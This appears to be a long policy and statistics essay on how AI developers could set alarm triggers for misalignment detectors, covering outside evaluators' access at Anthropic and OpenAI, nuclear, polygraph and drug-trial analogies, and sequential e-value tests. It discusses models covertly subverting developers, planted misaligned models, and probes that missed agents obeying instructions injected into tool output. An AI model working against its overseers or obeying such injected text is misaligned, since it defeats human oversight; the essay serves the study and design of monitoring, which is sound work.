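Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions meet the second condition. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

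Reviewers get the whole report except for redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they can publish criticism but not confidential information. Under the policy, Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering their questions, but it doesn't promise to let them run a detector on a model.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check. If Anthropic had a fixed-rate trigger, the reviewer might confirm that the company ran its detector on schedule without noticing that the detector never fired.

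METR now has better access than the policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get "employee-like access". According to Reuters, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

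### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI approves which employees it may talk to |
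| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | One training run; a second assessment, of monitors, isn't final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's six researchers can query intermediate checkpoints and read the reasoning and rewards from training runs. This is far more access than METR had in its early work on GPT-4.

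It is also less than Altman promised in September, when he too spoke of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

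The publication terms matter just as much. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but it can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

thezvi's most relevant criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An auditor of either trigger would have to do this, since a correct alarm achieves nothing if the developer ignores it.

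### What this access would allow

The assessors could do much of a posterior audit, but not the arithmetic, because OpenAI has published no prior, likelihood ratio or action level. Apollo will examine four claims that match the terms of Bayes' rule fairly well. The first, that training didn't reward subversion, concerns the prior. Two more, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion and that models haven't attempted it inside the company, concern results. The fourth, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, concerns the detection rate. If OpenAI attached a number to each claim, Apollo could recalculate the posterior and dispute the inputs. Apollo's readers might not be able to follow the audit if OpenAI had redacted the evidence.

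A fixed-rate audit needs hundreds of benign models that the developer hasn't seen, and the published terms don't provide for them. Apollo and METR can sample checkpoints, but checkpoints from one training run are closely related, and nobody has established that they are benign. METR could use the run's monitoring records to estimate how often OpenAI's monitors wrongly flag a transcript, which would be useful but isn't the share of benign models that a trigger would flag. Transluce could look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and might notice a test that no model could fail.

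METR's position at Anthropic looks more promising. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR has argued that outside researchers should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including to training code. With that access and enough computing power, METR could make its own benign and planted models from Anthropic's base models and run a frozen detector on all of them. It is unclear from public descriptions of METR's access whether it can train models.

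Outside auditors may also have little time. When METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people. A fixed-rate audit would use more computing power but require less judgment, because once the auditor has labeled the models, they only have to run a program and count how many it flags. The results would also be easier to publish. The number of models tested and flagged in each group, benign and planted, reveals almost nothing about how a developer builds its systems, so the developer would have little excuse for redacting it.

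## How have other fields chosen between the two?

Nuclear inspectors, who check whether material has gone missing from a country's plants, plan their tests around a fixed probability of a false alarm. US drug regulators also usually cap false positives, but in 2026 they explained in more detail when a prior should change the cap. The US agencies that screened employees with polygraphs couldn't make either approach work, because the test was too inaccurate and spies were too rare.

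### Plutonium that doesn't add up

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a plant's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with what its inspectors measure. Even when a plant's operators are honest, the two rarely match exactly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, measurements that leave the material intact have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, while chemical analysis of samples typically has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a discrepancy should worry them.

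The IAEA's detection goals specify how much material must be missing to matter, how quickly the agency should notice, with what probability, and with what risk of a false alarm. An advisory group proposed numbers for all four in 1977. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

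Suppose a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium between two inventories, and the discrepancy when none has been diverted has a standard deviation of 4 kilograms, or 0.5 percent of the amount handled. If the inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when more than 6.6 kilograms is missing. They would then detect a loss of 8 kilograms 64 percent of the time. At a plant ten times as large, with the same relative accuracy, the threshold would be 66 kilograms, and they would detect the same loss only 7 percent of the time, which is barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate at both plants.

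Under the IAEA's agreements with states, its technical conclusion gives the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure. The IAEA doesn't have to determine why the material is missing, whether anyone took it for a weapon, or who was responsible. A developer looking for misalignment can't avoid the question of motive as easily.

### Why not estimate how likely a country is to cheat?

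*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) assumes that a country that breaks a treaty does so strategically, although inspectors could in principle give each country a prior probability of cheating. It models inspection as a game between the inspector and the inspected country, and looks for a scheme that ideally makes the country choose to obey. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats this approach as an extension of ordinary hypothesis testing.

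A simple version shows how such a game can do without a prior. Let D be the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate. A country gains g from an undetected violation, loses c if the inspectors catch it, and loses f if they accuse it falsely. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

g(1 − D) − cD ≤ −fα

which rearranges to

D ≥ (g + fα) / (g + c)

If g and f are 1, c is 4 and α is 5 percent, the detection rate has to be at least 21 percent. Inspectors easily reach this rate at the smaller plant but not at the larger one. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) similarly finds that the two error probabilities are enough to work out the inspector's test, as long as neither side cares about timing.

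A prior would also depend on how well the inspections worked. Suppose 10 percent of countries cheat, and the inspectors act only when the probability of cheating reaches 50 percent. With the smaller plant's error rates, an alarm raises the probability to 59 percent, so they act. If this deters most cheats and only 1 percent of countries still cheat, the same alarm raises the probability to only 11 percent, so the inspectors stop acting and cheating becomes safe again. A fixed-rate trigger avoids this problem because an alarm has the same consequence however well countries have behaved.

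The example also shows why an alarm from a good inspection system may be hard to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that a more ambiguous system can be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. American officials had once wanted systems to give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance.

However, checking a country's accounts can't reveal material it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA has since put more weight on "State as a whole" considerations (IAEA, 2022). Under its "state-level concept", it uses a wider range of information about each country to plan inspections.

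Some member states, including Russia, objected that this gave the agency too much discretion and could lead it to treat countries unequally. In a paper that August, the IAEA (2014) promised that the approach would create no new obligations, would not discriminate among states with the same type of agreement, and would keep material accounts at the core of its work. The agency thus kept the test that everyone could check and used its judgment to decide where else to look. That judgment could also follow a formal rule. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses game theory to divide inspections among countries, in the spirit of a treaty that originally "stressed objectivity".

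Nuclear inspectors can calculate how large an honest plant's discrepancies should be from the accuracy of their instruments, so they don't need a reference set of honest countries. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how benign models will score on a detector. Deterrence also works differently, because a government can decide not to divert plutonium, but a model doesn't choose the goals that training gives it.

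### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the results to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and gave an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumed the test had an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would score higher than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time.

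The first two rows of the table come from the council's example, and the others follow from them.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of failing | 5 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
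| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly. The council said the polygraph gave agencies "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats, and it concluded that they shouldn't rely on it for screening.

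A posterior trigger wouldn't have made the test useful. A result would need a likelihood ratio of about 250 to raise the probability that someone is a spy to 20 percent. If spies' and non-spies' scores followed bell curves of equal width, only about one spy in 60 would get a result that extreme.

Real polygraphs are probably worse than the example assumes. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data. Under the bell-curve model, a test that accurate would flag roughly 2,500 loyal employees to catch eight spies. Even this is probably optimistic, since all 57 studies behind the council's accuracy estimate concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. People who lie in a laboratory may not resemble real liars, just as planted models may not resemble real misaligned ones. Field studies involve real stakes, but often nobody had independently established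 who was lying, and some examiners already knew the other evidence.

The council also found some evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others believe they are guilty. A posterior trigger could then count the same suspicion twice, once in the prior and once in the test score.

Some laboratory studies suggest that liars can learn to beat the test. IT World Canada reports that mental exercises such as silently counting backward can alter the body's responses. The council was especially worried about people who pose major security threats, because they have a strong reason to learn such methods and the resources to do so. We can infer little about how well the test works on them from its average accuracy on untrained people.

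Doctors often screen patients with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who test positive. The council said the polygraph had no such follow-up. It advised agencies that insisted on polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against the employee. It thought the tests might still deter some spies or prompt confessions because people believe they work, but that belief could also lead an agency to relax its other security measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records that the program went from covering more than 20,000 employees to covering between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

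Of the three cases, this one is the most like testing an AI model for misalignment, because examiners were looking for deception and had few confirmed examples of the kind they cared about. But some of the differences favor the developer. A developer that tests ten models a year with a 16 percent false-positive rate can expect one or two false alarms, not 1,598. The prior may also be much higher than one in a thousand. With Carlsmith's prior of 25 percent, failing even the more lenient polygraph in the table would raise the probability to about 63 percent. And unlike a security agency investigating an employee, a developer can copy a suspicious model, test it again under other conditions and train the copies, as the blue team did when it exposed Cedar.

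### When a useless drug seems to work

A drug trial produces a false positive when a drug with no effect appears to work. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness but doesn't specify an error rate. Companies usually test drugs at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a drug with no effect should pass a trial no more than 2.5 percent of the time.

For a long time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a second safeguard by requiring two well-controlled trials. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) explains that the legal standard was historically understood this way until 1997, when Congress explicitly allowed one trial plus other confirmatory evidence. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial at the customary significance level, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing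 two independent trials.

This matters most for drugs that were unlikely to work in the first place. The table assumes that a drug that works has a 90 percent chance of passing each trial.

| Prior probability that the drug works | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 35% | 1.4% |

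The FDA acknowledges this problem in a June draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). When a company relies on a single highly persuasive trial, the right significance level depends on the prior probability that the drug works, and 0.025 may be too lenient if that probability is low. With a prior of 10 percent, for example, the level would have to fall to about 0.003 to bring the share of passing drugs that are ineffective back down from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. This assumes the trial is large enough to still detect 90 percent of effective drugs.

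The FDA can judge the prior from early trials, what scientists know about the disease, and drugs that work similarly. It doesn't prescribe a formula, and it may sometimes accept a more lenient level. Mondaq expects the draft to give individual review divisions a lot of discretion.

### What the FDA wants from a Bayesian trial

A company can also use a prior directly in its analysis. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) gives the example of REBYOTA, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections. The main analysis of REBYOTA's final-stage trial formally included data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

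In a short summary of the draft, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the agency sets out what it expects from companies:

- They should state the prior in the trial protocol and justify it, including how much it influences the results.
- They should specify carefully what will count as success.
- They should show how well the design is likely to perform, generally by simulating many trials.
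- They should send the FDA these details before the trial begins, so that there is time to discuss them.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* (2026) describes three options in the FDA's draft guidance for defining a trial's success: choosing a posterior threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate, interpreting the posterior directly, or weighing benefits against risks.

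The first option can remove the advantage of having a prior. Suppose an earlier trial estimated a drug's effect at 2 standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The company uses this result as its prior for a second trial of the same size, and will claim success if the posterior probability that the drug works is at least 97.5 percent. The second trial needs a result only 0.77 standard errors above zero. A useless drug whose first result was due to chance would reach that threshold 22 percent of the time.

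The company would have to raise the posterior threshold to 99.7 percent to bring the second trial's false-positive rate back to 2.5 percent. The drug would then need a result of 1.96 standard errors, the same result it would need if the company ignored the earlier trial. The company would still report a posterior, but its decision would depend on the cap on false positives.

Supporters of Bayesian methods therefore had mixed reactions. A blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), called it discouraging that the FDA listed calibration to the false-positive rate first. The biostatistician Frank Harrell was more pleased, writing in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) that the FDA had put forward purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance for the first time. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji,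 2026) notes that companies can use measures other than the false-positive rate if the FDA agrees.

An AI developer could copy the FDA's procedure, but it has nothing like an earlier trial to base a prior on. Drug companies can also randomly assign some patients to a placebo for comparison, and a drug, unlike an AI model, can't act differently because it is being tested.

The false-positive cap also protects different people in the two fields. In drug regulation, it protects patients from a company that wants to sell a useless drug, since the company can't sell it until it passes testing. Under a fixed-rate trigger for misalignment, the cap protects the developer, which can continue unless the trigger is met.

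## Can one commitment use both?

The FDA's draft guidance combines the two triggers by letting a company report a posterior but setting the success threshold so that ineffective drugs rarely pass. An AI developer could instead use a fixed-rate alarm to start an investigation and a posterior to decide on any more drastic response. It could also track a single number that serves both purposes, or allow its detector to return "undecided".

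### An alarm first, then a probability

A two-stage promise might read:

> We will investigate any model whose score reaches a threshold that at most 1 percent of benign models reach. We will pause the model if, after the investigation, the probability that it is misaligned is at least 50 percent.

The developer can't avoid the investigation by arguing that misalignment is rare, because the alarm doesn't depend on a prior. The decision to pause takes the prior into account, so an alarm that is probably false doesn't stop a project.

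Suppose the developer uses the invented detector and the prior is 1 percent. The investigation is an independent test that 80 percent of misaligned models and 5 percent of benign ones fail. The results for 10,000 models would be as follows.

| | Misaligned models | Benign models | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Set off the alarm | 37 | 99 | 27% |
| Also fail the investigation | 30 | 5 | 86% |

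A posterior trigger with the same 50 percent level, but based on the detector alone, would also pause about five benign models and would catch only 10 misaligned ones.

A model that passes the investigation still has a 7 percent chance of being misaligned, seven times the prior. The commitment should therefore specify how low the probability must fall before the developer can close the case.

The 86 percent figure depends on the two tests being independent, and it falls if the same harmless quirk can trip both.

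| Benign models with an alarm that also fail the investigation | Share of models failing both that are misaligned |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 27% |

In the last row, the investigation adds nothing. To find out which row applies, the developer has to investigate benign models that have set off the alarm, and these are rare. Confirming the 5 percent figure with 95 percent confidence takes 59 such models, and finding that many means testing about 5,900 benign models.

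The second stage also can't catch 63 of the 100 misaligned models, because the first stage never sends them for investigation. If investigations take few resources, the developer can use a looser cap. With a 10 percent cap, 76 misaligned models would set off the alarm and 61 of them would also fail the investigation, along with about 50 benign ones. The exact scores would help separate these groups, because a model that barely reached the lower threshold and then failed the investigation has only a 22 percent chance of being misaligned. A developer that tests ten models a year would investigate about one benign model annually. The looser cap would also reduce the number of benign reference models needed from 299 to 29.

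Researchers already use fixed-rate alarms on individual actions. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a gate that reads an AI agent's internal states to stop unauthorized actions and sets its threshold at a fixed false-alarm rate on benign actions. But the actual false-alarm rate can exceed the intended one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on agents that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 18.7 to 20 percent. At a threshold meant to allow 5 percent, one probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions.

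A critic can fairly object that the pause, which matters most, still depends on a prior that nobody can check. After a model fails both tests, a developer with a prior of 25 percent would put the probability of misalignment above 99 percent, while one with a prior of 0.1 percent would put it at 37 percent and not pause. But failing both tests leaves much less room for a convenient prior than one alarm does. It has a likelihood ratio of about 595, so only a prior below 0.17 percent avoids the pause, and the developer can be required to publish its prior before the first test. Even a developer with a prior that low has to investigate, and an outsider can check that it did.

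### A running likelihood ratio

The developer could instead multiply the likelihood ratios from all its tests of a model and act when the product reaches 100. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a benign model at or below 1 percent, however often the developer checks the product.

The guarantee holds because the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 over all benign models. On the invented detector, a typical benign model scores 0 and gets a ratio of e^(−2), or about 0.14, but a few score high and get ratios large enough to bring the average up to 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when a hypothesis is true is called an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares an e-value to a gambler's winnings from betting against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

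Suppose a gambler starts with $1, reinvests everything in each new bet, and stops if she ever reaches $100. Because the bets are fair, she has at most $1 on average when she stops. If she reached $100 more than 1 percent of the time, her average would be more than $1, which is impossible. This is Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939:

P(running ratio ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

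In the following example, the developer runs the invented detector on the same model four times, and the scores are independent.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Running ratio | Posterior from a 0.1% prior | From a 1% prior | From a 25% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 48% |
| 2.2 | 11 | 30 | 2.9% | 23% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 20 | 2.0% | 17% | 87% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 148 | 13% | 60% | 98% |

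None of these scores reaches 2.33, the threshold for a 1 percent cap on a single test, but together they set off the alarm. The running ratio also suits people who want a posterior, because each reader can multiply it by their own prior odds, as the last three columns show. Readers with different priors can still agree that the developer has to act, even if they differ on how worrying the model is.

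Being able to keep testing makes the first test less likely to detect a misaligned model. A single score has to reach 3.30 to produce a ratio of 100, and only 10 percent of misaligned models score that high, compared with 37 percent that reach the usual threshold. But if the scores are independent, the evidence adds up quickly. At least 88 percent of misaligned models would set off the alarm within five tests, and nearly all within 20. The Bonferroni correction caught only 87 percent in 20 tests because it ignored every score below its high threshold.

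The developer can also change tests along the way. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality alone doesn't justify this. But *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a betting game in which it is valid, provided that each new bet is fair given everything seen so far. In practice, the developer has to fix the next test and its likelihood ratio before seeing the result.

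### When the assumed scores are wrong

The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the developer is wrong about how misaligned models score, because the average ratio among benign models stays at 1 whatever alternative the developer assumes. But the error makes misaligned models less likely to be detected. Suppose the developer assumes that misaligned models average 2, when they really average 0.5. The running ratio then typically shrinks with each test and is about 0.007 after five. From this ratio, a reader with a 25 percent prior would calculate a posterior probability of misalignment of 0.2 percent, when the correct figure is 38 percent.

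The developer can hedge by dividing its stake among several kinds of misalignment. If it bet half on a misaligned model averaging 2 and half on one averaging 0.5, the half that was right would have to grow 200-fold instead of 100-fold to reach the trigger. This delays detection only slightly, though a misaligned model averaging 0.5 would still take about 40 tests to catch.

A wrong assumption about how benign models score breaks the guarantee, as it does for a fixed-rate trigger, but the damage is greater. If benign models in a new generation scored 1 on average instead of 0, the bets would no longer be fair and every benign model would eventually set off the alarm.

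The same thing can happen when a model's scores aren't independent. Suppose each benign model has a fixed quirk that gives it the same score on every test. If that score is above 1, every test multiplies the running ratio by the same number above 1, and the ratio eventually reaches 100. About 16 percent of benign models score above 1, so the false-alarm rate would rise to about 16 percent. The second test reveals nothing new, so its correct ratio is 1, but the developer has to know this to use the correct ratio.

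If the developer doesn't know how two findings overlap, Ramdas and colleagues offer averaging the e-values as a cautious option. Suppose a detector gives a ratio of 20 and an audit gives 5. Multiplying them gives 100, which sets off the alarm, but the product is valid only if the audit's ratio is still fair given the detector's result. The average, 12.5, is valid however much the findings overlap, as long as the developer chose the weights in advance.

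A long clean record can also delay detection. If a model is benign for ten tests and then training gives it an unintended goal, its running ratio has typically fallen to about two in a billion by then, and it takes ten more tests to return to 1. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed models as a problem of detecting such changes quickly without too many false alarms. One remedy is to use averaging again. A developer that tests weekly for a year can divide its stake into 52 equal parts and start betting a new part each week. The part that starts when the model changes has to grow 5,200-fold instead of 100-fold, which typically takes only about two more tests.

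### Running ratios on AI systems

Researchers also use these methods on AI systems, though in recent examples they test runs, updates and error rates rather than whether a model is misaligned. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to check whether a system's risk has passed a set level as its data change. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies a betting test to language model updates and rejects a hypothesis as soon as the winnings reach 1/α.

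Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, come closest to what a commitment would need. They monitored AI agents solving problems step by step and tried to stop runs that would fail, while limiting how often they stopped runs that would have succeeded. They estimated the likelihood ratio from past runs. On two of the three data sets they feature, a version of the 1/α threshold stopped too many successful runs, probably because the estimated ratios were slightly wrong. On questions that require combining several documents, it stopped 41 percent of successful runs, when the limit was 40 percent.

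To solve this, they recorded the highest running ratio in each of a set of successful runs and applied the order-statistic rule to those values. On the same questions, this rule stopped 31 percent of the successful runs and 78 percent of the failing ones. A few hundred past runs were enough to set it up.

This experience supports the main objection to the running ratio, which is that the developer must know the whole distribution of benign models' scores, including how one model's scores vary from test to test. The order-statistic rule does not require the whole distribution.

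The developer could instead set the threshold on benign models, as Sadhuka and colleagues do. For a 1 percent cap, it would again need 299 of them, and it would have to decide in advance how many tests to run. Alternatively, it could make its bets fair for a range of benign behavior. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) do this in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* to check whether an environment matches a model of it, and they tested their monitors on 925 problems. For the invented detector, replacing the ratio with e^(1.5s − 1.875) keeps the guarantee for any benign average up to 0.5, but catching a misaligned model then typically takes about four tests instead of two or three. The new number also isn't the right likelihood ratio for every reader. One who thinks benign models average 0 would get too low a posterior from it.

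### Letting the detector answer "undecided"

The developer can also use a running ratio to clear models. If it clears those whose ratio falls to 1/20, Ville's inequality in reverse ensures that it clears at most 5 percent of misaligned models, provided those models score as the developer assumed. The developer reaches no decision on models whose ratio stays between 1/20 and 100. This procedure is close to the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a running likelihood ratio with no lower limit is the same as Wald's test without the option of accepting the hypothesis.

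The method of Rava and Gang creates an undecided zone for a single score and doesn't assume any shape for the score distributions. Applied to AI models, it works like this:

1. The developer builds and freezes a detector, then scores a separate set of benign and misaligned models whose labels it knows.
2. It considers every pair of thresholds. The detector would clear models below the lower one, flag models above the upper one, and give no verdict in between.
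3. For each pair, it counts verdicts and mistakes among the benign models and again among the misaligned ones. It keeps the pairs with strong enough evidence that both error rates are under their caps.
4. From those pairs, it takes the highest clearing threshold and the lowest flagging threshold, which leaves as few models undecided as possible.

With 95 percent confidence, both caps then hold for all future models that get a verdict, as long as each kind of model keeps scoring as before. The proof uses a running ratio to correct for trying so many pairs. In simulations with two bell curves, a simpler method without this correction, which only required both caps to hold on the sample, broke at least one cap in 50 to 77 percent of runs. Rava and Gang's method did so in at most 0.5 percent.

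If the commitment caps the share of benign models flagged among those that receive a verdict, the share flagged among all benign models can't exceed that cap either, so the commitment keeps its fixed-rate guarantee. It also limits how many misaligned models the developer clears, which a plain fixed-rate trigger doesn't do.

Strict caps leave many cases undecided, however. On the invented detector with 10 percent caps, an ideal rule clears models scoring below 0.6, flags those above 1.4 and leaves 19 percent undecided. With 1 percent caps, it leaves 81 percent undecided. When Rava and Gang predicted whether people charged with crimes would reoffend, their method left 64 percent of people undecided with 25 percent caps and 96 percent with 20 percent caps.

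The method also needs labeled examples of both misaligned and benign models. With 10 percent caps, a pair of thresholds is certain to pass if it gives verdicts on 51 models of each kind without a mistake. The method always returns "undecided" when one kind is missing, so a developer couldn't use AuditBench alone, which has 56 models with planted misalignment but no benign ones. Adding benign models would fix that, but the limit on missed misalignment would still apply only to misaligned models that score like the planted ones.

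The commitment has to specify what the developer must do when a model is undecided. If the developer can carry on as usual, it benefits from a poor detector, since a detector that leaves every model undecided satisfies both caps. If it has to pause, it will pause at least 19 percent of benign models in the example with 10 percent caps. A more workable rule would treat an undecided model as not cleared. The developer could keep using it under its current restrictions but could not widen access, and would have to run a second test, named in advance, within a fixed time. With the invented detector, two independent scores per model would be enough for an ideal rule with 10 percent caps to leave no model undecided. If the second score only repeated the first, the same 19 percent would stay undecided, so the commitment also needs a final step, such as restricting the model further.

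What the commitment requires after an undecided result should also depend on why the result was undecided. In one of Gao's experiments, only 23 independent benign cases were available for setting the threshold, too few to support even a 10 percent cap on the false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore gave no verdicts, and Gao did not count its lack of false alarms as a success. If a developer's detector is undecided because the reference set is too small, the commitment should require the developer to collect more models.

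*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to audits that look for weak spots in an AI system's performance. Auditors choose each new question based on earlier answers and keep two running scores. One can show that the system has a weak spot, and the other that the auditor's strategy won't find one. The audit continues until one score crosses its limit. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But a pass shows that the system has no weak spots only if the auditor's strategy would have found any that existed.

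A developer could still leave every inconvenient model in the undecided zone. Under pressure to release, it would prefer an undecided result to an alarm, and could get one by choosing strict caps or weak follow-up tests. Deadlines and restrictions make this less attractive, and an outsider can check both. The outsider can also count how many models end up undecided. If most do, the developer has little basis for claiming that it has checked its models.
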